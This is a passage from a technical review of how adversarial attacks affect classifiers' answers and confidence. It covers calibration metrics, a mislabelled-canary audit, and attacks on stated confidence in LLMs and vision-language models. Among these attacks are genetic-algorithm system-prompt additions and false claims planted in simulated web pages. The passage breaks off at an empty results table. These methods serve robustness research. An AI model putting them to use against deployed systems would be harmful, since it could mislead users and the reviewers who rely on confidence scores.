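Inputs can also differ in how much effort an attack needs. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran two step-by-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Images at similar distances from the decision boundary needed different numbers of steps, and the correlation between distance and steps was low. They argue that an attack may take a winding path, so the straight-line distance does not determine the number of steps. But the number also depends on the attack and its step size, and the measured distances were only upper bounds on the true ones. The number of steps measures the effort of finding an adversarial example, which matters most when the attacker has little time or few queries.

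Nayak and colleagues therefore combined distance with a second factor, how much fine detail one can remove from an image before the model's answer changes. They scaled both from 0 to 1, took the harmonic mean and flagged low-scoring images for human review. A robust network was wrong on 35.2% of the images flagged by the combined score, against 23.5% with distance alone. These appear to be errors on unaltered images, so the score may help to find ordinary mistakes, but this test doesn't establish that it predicts flips.

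Another score tracks the margin as the budget grows. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, attacked each image at ten budgets and averaged the lowest probability margins they found, counting a margin as zero once the model was wrong. Two networks with robust accuracies of 76.34% and 76.28% scored 0.589 and 0.725. However, high confidence also raises the score. When they trained the second network without synthetic images, its robust accuracy fell to 63.74% but its score rose slightly, to 0.729.

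### An audit with mislabelled training images

To expose a model's weakest points, Jung and Szyller proposed an audit that plants mislabelled examples, or canaries, in the training data. They first trained a reference model on the original CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they took the margin m between the correct label and the runner-up and estimated how low an attacker could push it:

s(x) = m(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓ m(x)‖₁

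The last term adds up the absolute values of the gradient over all pixels. For a linear model, it equals the fall in the margin when every pixel moves by ε in the most harmful direction, as in the panda attack. Jung and Szyller chose the 500 images with the lowest values, 1% of the training set, and replaced each correct label with the runner-up without changing the images.

They then trained new models on these data with three forms of adversarial training. The Madry method is the standard form, MART puts more weight on misclassified images, and TRADES explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. A canary counts as learned if the trained model gives it the false label. For each learned canary, a 20-step attack searched for a perturbation of at most 8/255 that restored the original label. The recovery rate is the share of learned canaries for which the attack succeeded.

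| Defence | Attack success rate on test images | Canaries learned | Recovery rate among learned canaries | Recovered, as a share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

The success rates differ by about 3 percentage points and the recovery rates by 27. Recovery often took only a small change. For the Madry model, a change of 4/255 was enough to recover 61.13% of the learned canaries. Planting the canaries changed robust accuracy by less than two points for each defence. Jung and Szyller also moved the TRADES canaries closer to the decision boundary and retrained the model. After two rounds of this, the recovery rate was 73.81%.

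Canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images. With randomized smoothing, the mean Euclidean radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, a method that bounds the model's scores over all permitted alterations, the mean ℓ∞ radii were 0.0459 and 0.0090, or about 11.7/255 and 2.3/255. The radius was zero for 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries. No attack restored a label within a certified radius, so the audit found no certificate violations.

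Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses systematic weaknesses. The recovery rates are weak evidence for this, because a recovery corrects a wrong answer rather than flipping a right one. In addition, the canaries are training images chosen for their low estimated margins, while the success rates come from the whole test set. A recovery rate of 91.10% therefore does not mean that an attacker could flip 91% of any group of correctly answered inputs.

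A control experiment with the Madry model supports this reading. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar value of s(x), whose label they left unchanged. The model gave the runner-up label to only 23.80% of these images, but an attack restored the correct label for 99.16% of those. So wrong answers on such images are easy to undo even without false labels in training, and the false labels mainly made the wrong answers more common.

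The audit is also a poor basis for ranking the defences. Each recovery rate covers only the canaries that the model learned, and counting all 500 changes the order. Madry has the highest rate among learned canaries but the lowest among all 500. The canaries also differ between defences, because each defence had its own reference model. Even reference models that differed only in their training seed shared only 125 to 134 of their 500 canaries.

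The gap between Madry and MART is small enough to be noise. Three Madry models trained with different seeds had recovery rates from 88.45% to 91.10%, and MART had a higher rate than Madry when canaries made up 2% of the training set. The gap between Madry and TRADES is much larger than the variation between seeds, but memorization may explain part of it. In a separate Madry experiment, putting ten copies of each canary in the training set instead of one raised the share learned from 25.0% to 60.2% and lowered the recovery rate from 65.60% to 35.88%. The TRADES model learned almost all its canaries and trained for 200 passes over the data, compared with 150 for Madry and 120 for MART. Its recovery rate may therefore be low because it learned the false labels more firmly, not because it is more robust.

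A fairer comparison would plant the same images with the same false labels for every defence and use only the canaries that all the models learned. A more direct test of how easily ordinary inputs break would measure the smallest successful perturbation on correctly labelled test images, including a common set close to the models' decision boundaries.

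## How confidence and calibration change under attack

The measures in the previous section describe how far an attacker has to go to change a model's answer. An attack also changes the probabilities the model assigns to the labels, sometimes by a large amount even when the answer stays the same. To compare these changes in two models, a researcher needs each model's probabilities for all labels on each input, before and after the attack.

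### Measuring the change for each input

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to the correct label of input x, and m(x) its margin. If x′ is the altered input, the change in the correct answer's probability and the change in margin are

Δp = p(x′) − p(x)

Δm = m(x′) − m(x)

If the attack flips the model's prediction, the researcher also records the model's confidence in its wrong answer. The table shows these measures for three invented inputs, with margins computed from probabilities.

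| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label before | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Highest wrong label before | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Correct label after | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Highest wrong label after | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Change in top confidence | 0 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Δp | −0.85 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Δm | −1.70 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Confidence in wrong answer | 0.90 | no flip | 0.60 |

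The change in top confidence is misleading here because it can compare the probabilities of different labels. For input 1, the model went from 90% confidence in the right answer to 90% confidence in a wrong one, so the change is zero even though the attack succeeded. Input 2 has the largest change, but it is the only input that the model still answers correctly.

Δp and Δm can also differ. When the correct label's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the answer stays the same if the lost probability spreads over many wrong labels, but flips if most of it goes to one label that already had 0.35. Δp is −0.20 in both cases, but Δm is more negative in the second.

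Δp depends on the temperature, so comparing it between two models is fair only after recalibrating each on clean held-out data. Another option is to compare the ratio of raw-score margins, m(x′)/m(x), which stays the same when the temperature changes because both margins are multiplied by the same number. However, the ratio is unstable for inputs whose original margin, m(x), is close to zero.

Comparing two models on these measures works like the paired tests for flips. Suppose the correct answer's probability drops by an average of 0.45 for model A and 0.38 for model B on the same 1,000 inputs, and the difference between the two drops has a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs. The average difference is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.10.

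Confidence in wrong answers takes more care to compare, because each model has its own set of flips. A difference in average confidence over all flips could come from the inputs rather than the models, so the comparison should use only the shared flips (240 in the running example). Both attacks should also use the same stopping rule. An attack that stops at the first success, as TextFooler does, tends to leave the wrong answer only slightly ahead, while one that continues to the end of its budget can produce much higher confidence.

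### Attacks that keep the label

An attacker may want to change only a model's confidence. Lowering its confidence in correct answers can flood human reviewers with cases that need no review, and raising it in wrong answers can let those errors skip review. If every predicted label stays the same, the attack success rate is zero and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, however much the confidence changes.

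Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four attacks of this kind on image classifiers in *Calibration Attacks*. The underconfidence attack reduces the gap between the top label's probability and the runner-up's. The overconfidence attack raises the top label's probability towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, so the attacker must know which answers are right. The random attack picks a random target confidence for each image and moves the model's confidence towards it. The black-box version of each attack tries random changes to the image within the perturbation budget, and keeps a change only if it moves the confidence in the desired direction without changing the label.

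The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's accuracy was about 88% throughout.

| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random | 0.514 | 0.558 |

With accuracy q and K classes, the highest ECE that a label-preserving attack could reach is 1 − q/K. It would reach this limit if every wrong answer had confidence 1 and every right answer had confidence 1/K, the lowest a top label can have. The wrong answers would then contribute 1 − q to the ECE and the right ones q(1 − 1/K), which add up to 1 − q/K. Here the limit is 0.99, well above the measured 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their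 objective for right answers is probably another reason, since it reaches its minimum once two labels tie, when the confidence can still be near 0.5.

The overconfidence attack had much less effect on ECE because the network was already confident and mostly right. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, it improved the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028 because the network had been slightly underconfident, with 96.6% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.936. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the attack lowered the ECE on all three datasets in the study. ECE therefore doesn't measure how much an attack changed a model's confidence, and it can improve even when the attack moves every probability in a harmful direction.

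Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images on which ResNet-50 was about 90% confident, the median was 5.7 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 31 to raise it by ten. Part of this difference comes from the probability scale. With two labels, a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a lead of 2.2 in raw scores. Lowering confidence to 0.80 reduces this lead by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 increases the lead by 2.4. For images that started at 80%, moving ten points down or up changes the lead by 0.5 or 0.8, and the medians were much closer, at 4.3 and 7.0 queries. Equal changes in probability can require very different changes in raw scores, which is a good reason to record the raw-score margin as well as Δp.

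These attacks can be hard to detect. Obadinma and colleagues scored existing detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. A detector that examines image frequencies scored 100% against the ordinary black-box attack on CIFAR-100, 70.5% against its underconfidence version and 52.3% against its overconfidence version. It scored 94.2% against the white-box overconfidence attack.

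### Comparing models by ECE

When labels do change, accuracy and confidence move together and ECE becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, as often happens under attack. The absolute values in the formula then make no difference, and the sum over bins simplifies to

ECE = mean confidence − accuracy

A model with 60% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.90 therefore has the same ECE (0.30) as one with 40% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.70, even though the second model gives many more wrong answers.

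A common alternative is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. One version uses only the model's top answer. It averages (confidence − 1)² over right answers and confidence² over wrong ones. The full version uses the probabilities of all labels:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the probability of label k for input i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Lower is better in both versions. Suppose that there are ten classes, that each model has the same confidence in every answer, and that it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine labels:

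| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Brier score, top answer only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Brier score, all labels | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The top-answer version of the Brier score also gives a tie. With accuracy a and constant confidence c, it equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a), and a(1 − a) is the same at 40% accuracy as at 60%. Below 50% accuracy, this term falls as the model gets worse, because its answers become more predictably wrong. The full version separates the two models because it also penalizes the low probability they give the correct label. Researchers who compare models under attack should use the full version and report accuracy beside it, because a single Brier score doesn't show how much of a difference comes from calibration.

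ECE has a similar problem at low accuracy. If an attack causes an error on every input, the ECE equals the mean confidence. A model that is wrong every time with confidence 0.20 has an ECE of 0.20, which is lower than that of either model in the table.

A small rise in ECE can hide a large fall in accuracy, as it must have in one of Obadinma and colleagues' experiments. They ran the white-box underconfidence attack against a vision transformer and gave the altered images to an ensemble that averages the transformer's probabilities with ResNet-50's. The ensemble's mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so accuracy was at least 89% before the attack and at most 69% after it. The attack kept the transformer's labels but must have changed the ensemble's answer on at least a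 fifth of the images.

A signed version of the ECE shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the absolute values. In its results, a positive number means underconfidence and a negative one means overconfidence, although its printed formula has the opposite sign. Without absolute values, the sum equals accuracy minus mean confidence, however the examples are binned. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel, as in the two-bin example in the first section, so the signed value is most useful alongside the ECE.

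Binning adds noise as well. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE in a finite sample, because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance. In a bin with n predictions and accuracy a, the average gap from chance alone is about

0.8 · √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 1,000 predictions spread evenly over 15 bins, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 if its accuracy is near 95% and about 0.05 if it is near 50%. An attack that halves accuracy can therefore raise the ECE by about 0.03 without making calibration worse. With 10,000 predictions, the effect is about a third as large. To estimate the noise level for a particular model, a researcher can repeatedly draw right and wrong answers at random, using the model's actual confidences as the probabilities of being right, and compute the ECE each time.

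Obadinma and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, which doesn't use bins. It sorts the predictions from lowest to highest confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness, and divides the largest absolute value of that total by the number of predictions. The two models in the table above would still tie on this measure, at 0.30.

### Making wrong answers look more certain than right ones

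Many uses of confidence depend only on how it ranks answers. A system that sends the least certain answers to a person works as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. AUROC measures this ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked this order in four models that answer questions about pictures. They changed only the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and required the full text of the answer to stay the same. They tested seven ways of measuring each model's confidence, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. For each of three question sets, they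 used 1,000 questions per model, half of which the model had answered correctly.

In each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC of the seven readings was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean pictures and at most 0.09 under attack. Of the 84 individual results under attack, 83 were below 0.5, which means the models were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

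These results assume that the attacker knows which answers are right, which makes reversing the order fairly easy. If a right answer has confidence 0.80, a wrong one has 0.60, and the attacker can move each by 0.15, they end up at 0.65 and 0.75. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore treat this attack as an upper bound on the damage. They also tested an attacker who doesn't know which answers are right, and who lowers high confidence and raises low confidence. For the two readings they tested this way, the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. Perfectly reversing the original order would give an AUROC of one minus the clean score, or between 0.17 and 0.28 for readings with clean scores like those above. This attacker achieved much of the possible reversal, but not all.

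The exception among the 84 results had an AUROC of 0.52. To explain it, Khanmohammadi and colleagues divide the pairs of right and wrong answers into those with the same text and those with different texts. If w is the share of pairs with the same text, then

AUROC = w · AUROC(same text) + (1 − w) · AUROC(different text)

When a right and a wrong answer have the same text, the text doesn't show which is right, and the attack succeeds if it can make their confidence ranges overlap. In the exceptional case, about half of the pairs had the same text, and the ranges overlapped for only 36% of those pairs, the lowest figure in the main results. In most of the other cases with this breakdown, the ranges overlapped for more than 75% of the same-text pairs.

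An attack that holds the answer fixed can still change the probabilities of all other words. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues also kept the full probability distribution over each next word close to the original, 62% of the effect remained, so most of it did not depend on large changes to those probabilities. They found that reading confidence from a separate model worked as a defense only if the attacker could neither query that model nor compute its gradients. Training the internal classifiers to resist the attack did not help, because the more robust classifiers were worse at indicating which answers were right.

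With a confidence threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures, the attack caused up to 84.8% of the rejected wrong answers to be accepted. For one model and question set, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. The exact percentages would differ in use because half of all answers in the test were wrong by design. But even after adjusting for each model's natural error rate, accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using the threshold.

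### Adversarial training and other defences

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared the confidence of 71 adversarially trained image models with that of ordinary networks of the same designs. One of the attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and keeps the image within the budget. Under PGD, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was 0.27 for the adversarially trained models and 0.68 for the ordinary ones.

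These numbers are hard to reconcile with the usual definition of ECE. The ordinary networks also score 0.67 on clean images, where they are about 95% accurate and very confident, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy should be only a few hundredths. Under attack they are almost always wrong, so the gap should be close to their confidence, which the paper describes as high. Perhaps the paper's formula raises each gap to a power before averaging. If the power is large, the result approaches the largest gap in any single bin, which may contain very few images.

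On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the adversarially trained models had a mean ECE of 0.23, no better than the ordinary networks' 0.22. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, and that for the ordinary networks it is then just the average confidence in wrong answers. But that would mean these networks were only 22% confident in their wrong answers, which contradicts the paper's finding that they are highly confident in them.

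The AUROC results are better evidence. For one ordinary 18-layer network, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.09 under PGD. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, the figures were 0.85 and 0.96. Averaged over all models, the advantage of adversarial training mostly disappeared under a black-box attack. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks adapt to the gradient-based attacks used in training rather than becoming better calibrated in general.

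Ledda and colleagues later tested 23 adversarially trained models with attacks aimed at confidence itself. They used 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ran 150 steps of PGD. Their overconfidence attack pushes the predicted label's probability towards 1, while their underconfidence attack pushes all probabilities towards equality and doesn't require the label to stay the same. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

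H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which is zero if one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 2.3 for ten classes, if all labels are equally likely. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks reach for an image is its uncertainty span. The table gives four of the CIFAR-10 models, with signed ECE (positive for underconfidence) and the mean span.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Signed ECE, clean | After overconfidence attack | After underconfidence attack | Uncertainty span |
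|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Addepalli2022 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Xu2023 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Pang2022 | 89.0% | 63.4% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Xu2023 and Pang2022 have almost the same robust accuracy and similar attack success rates (32% and 29%), but an attacker can move Xu2023's entropy about twice as far as Pang2022's. Another test used entropy to distinguish images of unseen classes from images of familiar ones. The attack reduced Xu2023's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.35, the largest fall among the six models tested.

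Most of the 23 models were underconfident on clean images, and 14 did not become overconfident on average even after the overconfidence attack. Ledda and colleagues explain this with a two-class model of adversarial training. Suppose that the true probability of a class is z and the attacker can shift the network's probability by β in either direction. Minimizing the expected loss under attack then gives the output

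α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, this is 0.74, so training with an attacker makes the network less confident than it should be on clean images. Ledda and colleagues conclude that existing adversarially trained models may make special defences against attacks on confidence unnecessary.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because a narrow uncertainty span is partly a result of low confidence. Addepalli2022 has one of the narrowest spans, and its mean confidence on clean images is only about 0.47, although it classifies 86% of them correctly. A useless model that gave every label the same probability for every image would have a span of zero. Kang2021 has the narrowest span, but its design makes gradients misleading, so Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable.

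Low confidence also makes robust models appear better calibrated under ordinary attacks than on clean images. Pang2022 has a mean confidence of about 0.69 on clean images and an accuracy of 89%, a gap of 0.20. If an attack reduced its accuracy to 63% and left its confidence unchanged, the gap would shrink to 0.06 only because accuracy fell.

Obadinma and colleagues tried several defences against their maximum miscalibration attack. Temperature scaling made ResNet-50 better calibrated on clean CIFAR-100 images but did nothing against the attack, which left its ECE at 0.643. Adversarial training reduced this to 0.431 but lowered accuracy from 88% to 79%. The ECE of three leading adversarially trained models with a different architecture rose much less under attack, from between 0.14 and 0.19 to between 0.21 and 0.25, but these models were only 62% to 69% accurate.

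Their own method, compression scaling, reduced the ECE under attack to 0.218 without changing any labels. It maps low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that the classifier is usually right. Part of the improvement is probably due to a weakness of ECE. A model can have an ECE of zero if it gives every answer the same confidence, like the model in the first section that always answers "cat", and compression scaling moves a model in this direction. It also seems to preserve the order of the confidences. If so, wrong answers that the attack gave higher confidence than right ones still have higher confidence after the defence. Comparing the AUROC before and after the defence would show whether it restored any useful information.

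### Certified limits on confidence

A certificate can also bound the effect of any attack within the budget on a model's confidence. Obadinma and colleagues describe two such methods. The first, from 2020, extends randomized smoothing to give a lower bound on the smoothed model's expected confidence for an image. When Obadinma and colleagues applied it to images from their own attacks, the bounds were not significantly different from those for the original images, but the attacks affected the smoothed model's accuracy. The second, by Emde and colleagues (2023), bounds the calibration error of a set of predictions.

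The step from single images to a whole set is simplest for the Brier score of the top answer. Suppose that a certificate guarantees each label and also gives a lowest and highest possible confidence. The worst case is the lowest confidence for every right answer and the highest for every wrong one. Take 100 predictions, of which 80 are right with confidence 0.9 and 20 are wrong with confidence 0.6. If the certificate guarantees at least 0.7 for the right answers and at most 0.8 for the wrong ones, then

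clean score = 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.08

worst case = 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.20

No permitted alteration can raise the score above 0.20.

The exact worst case is harder to find for ECE, because moving one prediction to another bin changes the averages of both bins. But ECE is never larger than the average distance between each confidence and its outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), which gives a limit of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40 in the example. The true worst case may be much lower, so two models with different limits may have the same worst case. These limits hold only while the labels are certified. If an attacker could change some of the labels, the worst case for those inputs would be a confident wrong answer.

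### Confidence stated in words

A language model can also write its confidence as part of its answer, such as "B, 80%". Users of commercial models often have to rely on this number because the service doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. The model generates the number as text, so it may not match the probability the model gives to the answer.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the stated confidence of two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They adapted TextFooler to use the stated confidence in place of a classifier's probability scores. Another attack repeatedly replaced, swapped or deleted words at random to find changes that lowered the stated confidence. They used 200 questions from each of three collections and asked for confidence in four ways, including directly and after step-by-step reasoning. The table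 gives averages over all of these.

| | Adapted TextFooler | Random word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with lower confidence | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Average fall in confidence | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Right answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 34.9% | 74.0% |

The answers changed much more than the confidence, even though the attacks targeted confidence. In one test, random typos changed a third of GPT-3.5's right answers, but its average confidence fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%. Input 1 in the first table shows the same pattern, where the model moves from a confident right answer to an equally confident wrong one. Some of the changed answers may not be flips in the strict sense, because the alterations can change a question's meaning and because one of the four ways of asking draws several answers at random.

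Obadinma and Zhu also tested film-review sentences from an existing collection of adversarial examples that were not aimed at confidence. These reduced the models' accuracy but lowered their average stated confidence by at most 5%, which Obadinma and Zhu describe as robustness. However, confidence that stays the same while accuracy falls is a calibration failure, unless the model was underconfident to begin with. In another experiment, they deleted the words of each question one by one in order of influence. The answers changed more and more often, but even with most of the question missing, average confidence differed from the original by less than 15%, so stated confidence seems to depend only weakly on the question.

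Prompts that produced lower confidence before the attack were easier to attack. When the model had to give a confidence for each step of its reasoning, its average confidence was usually lower than with the other prompts, and the attacks reduced it by more and on more questions. This may be partly because the other prompts produced confidence scores near 90% almost regardless of the input. A small fall in average confidence is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a comparison of two models should check whether stated confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers on clean questions.

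Another attack adds a fixed series of words to the system prompt, the instructions that apply to every question. Obadinma and Zhu searched for these words with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates. For Llama-3-8B, the words they found lowered average confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words about confidence. For GPT-3.5, the drops were only 1.6 and 0.8 points, though a version with more natural sentences lowered confidence by 6.7 points.

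In smaller tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, attacks on the questions lowered average confidence by 4 to 7 points and changed 13% to 27% of right answers. All four models are now far behind the best available, so these numbers may not apply to current models.

The usual defences for prompts also change the confidence they are meant to protect. Paraphrasing the prompt, for example, changed Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence by up to 25 points even when there was no attack. A test of such a defence therefore needs to compare confidence with and without it on both unattacked and attacked questions, to separate the defence's own effect on confidence from any protection it offers.

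## Judging flips and confidence together

Many systems return a model's answer only if its confidence meets a threshold, and otherwise withhold the answer or send it to a person. A flip then does less harm if the wrong answer's confidence is below the threshold, though someone still has to deal with the input.

### What a threshold does to the cost of a flip

Suppose again that models A and B both answer the same 1,000 clean inputs correctly, and that an attack flips 400 for each. With a threshold of 0.8, the results under attack might be:

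| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers returned | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers returned | 570 | 360 |
| Correct answers withheld | 30 | 240 |

Both success rates are 40%, but A returns three times as many wrong answers as B, while B withholds 540 answers and A only 130. If withholding any answer costs 1 and returning a wrong one costs w, the totals are

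cost of A = 130 + 300w

cost of B = 540 + 100w

These are equal at w = 410/200, so B is better when w exceeds 2.05.

The threshold also has to do better than two simpler policies. Returning every answer gives a penalty of 400w for either model, and withholding every answer gives a penalty of 1,000. Returning everything has the lowest penalty when w is below 1.3, and withholding everything has the lowest when w is above 4.6. Between these values, it is best to use the threshold, with A for w up to 2.05 and B above that.

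If confidence were well calibrated, w would determine the best threshold. Returning an answer with confidence p has an expected penalty of (1 − p)w, which is less than the penalty of 1 for withholding it if p is above 1 − 1/w. When w is 5, the best threshold would therefore be 0.8. But at w = 5, withholding every answer would give a lower penalty than using either model here, because 34% of the answers A returns are wrong, and 22% of B's. If confidence were calibrated, at most 20% of answers above 0.8 would be wrong.

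These costs assume that the attacker alters every input. Suppose instead that the attacker alters one input in ten, and that on clean inputs the threshold withholds 50 of A's 1,000 answers and 200 of B's. B is then better only if

0.1 × (200w − 410) > 0.9 × 150

or when w is above 8.8. The rarer the attacks, the more the withheld clean answers count. Attacks that fail to flip an answer can also add to the cost by pushing correct answers below the threshold. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, therefore recommend testing a threshold both for the wrong answers it lets through and for the extra review work that attacks create.

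McNemar's test can't compare these penalties because it uses only the flips. Each model now gets a penalty of 0, 1 or w on each input, so the researcher needs to average the difference between the two models' penalties over all inputs and use the paired standard error from earlier.

### Success-fail curves

Using the same threshold for both models may be unfair, since confidence depends on temperature and training. B might return fewer wrong answers only because it is less confident about everything. A success-fail curve, which Goodfellow uses to compare attacks, shows every threshold at once, with one point for each. Its vertical axis is the share of clean inputs that the model answers correctly with enough confidence to pass. Its horizontal axis is the share of attacked inputs that it answers wrongly with enough confidence to pass. A better model has a curve closer to the upper left corner.

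Here are some invented points for A and B that match the example above:

| Threshold | A: correct clean answers returned | A: wrong answers returned under attack | B: correct clean answers returned | B: wrong answers returned under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 8% | 60% | 5% |

A with a threshold of 0.95 returns as many correct clean answers as B does at 0.8, and fewer wrong answers under attack. An operator who can accept losing 20% of clean answers should choose A, even though B looks much safer when both thresholds are 0.8. Lowering all of a model's confidences without changing their order moves the point for each threshold along the curve but doesn't change the curve.

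Another solution is to compare the models at one confidence threshold each, chosen by the same rule so that the comparison is fair. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set each model's threshold to keep 99% of its correct answers on held-out clean images, so the attack doesn't affect the choice. On photographs of house numbers, the threshold was 0.56 for an adversarially trained network and about 0.6 for one trained with their own method.

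### Attacks that seek confident errors

Many attacks try only to change the model's answer, which can make a confidence threshold look safer than it is. Suppose an attacker finds two altered versions of an image in a ten-class task. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 0.01 and each wrong label has 0.11. In the second, the correct label has 0.15 and one wrong label has 0.85. An attack that minimizes the correct label's probability will choose the first version, which a threshold of 0.8 blocks, even though the second would have passed.

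An attacker who faces a threshold should therefore prefer the more confident error, as Goodfellow points out. If the threshold is at least one half, the attacker doesn't need to know it to attack a single input. No two labels can both have a probability above one half, so any wrong label that reaches the threshold is also the model's answer, and the attacker should always try to raise the probability of a wrong label. Knowing the threshold does help when the attacker has many inputs and limited computation, because the attacker can stop working on inputs that already pass.

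Stutz and colleagues trained a network to become less confident as an image changes more. For an image altered by δ within a budget ε, the training target mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · 1/K, where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰

The weight λ is 1 for a clean image, 0.35 at a tenth of the budget and 0.001 at half of it. The model should then assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for adversarial examples, and its confidence should fall below the threshold.

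To test this, they maximized the confidence of wrong labels, using seven attacks with 84 restarts in total, and kept the most confident error for each image. The table gives the rate of errors that passed the threshold on the house numbers. This rate includes errors on clean images, and its denominator excludes the few images that no permitted alteration brings above the threshold.

| Training | Best single attack run | Most confident error from all runs |
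|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Stutz and colleagues' method | 23.6% | 39.1% |

The new method reduces confident errors by more than half when measured with the best single run, but by only 30% when all runs are combined. A network that learns to give low confidence under attack is harder for an attack to search, so a weak attack overstates its robustness more than that of the network it is compared with.

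The benefit also varied with the data and the attack. On CIFAR-10, the new method had a higher rate of confident errors than ordinary adversarial training under the type of attack used in training (68.4% against 62.7%). Under attacks limited by Euclidean distance, which neither network was trained on, its rate was much lower (52.2% against 98.4%).

### Flips and confidence in fast decision models

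In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded both flips and confidence for four decision models. These models choose from a list of options and return a probability for each, without writing out any reasoning, so they can answer in a fraction of a second. In each of the 1,440 tasks, the model has to read some numbers on a simulated web page, do a calculation and click the right answer. The tasks cover six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty, with 30 tasks for each combination.

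Every task has a clean page and two altered pages that each contain a false claim, one about the answer and the other about what the data mean. The original numbers, question and options stay the same, so the correct answer doesn't change. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Success, claim about the answer | Success, claim about the data | Success of at least one |
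|---|---|---|---|---|
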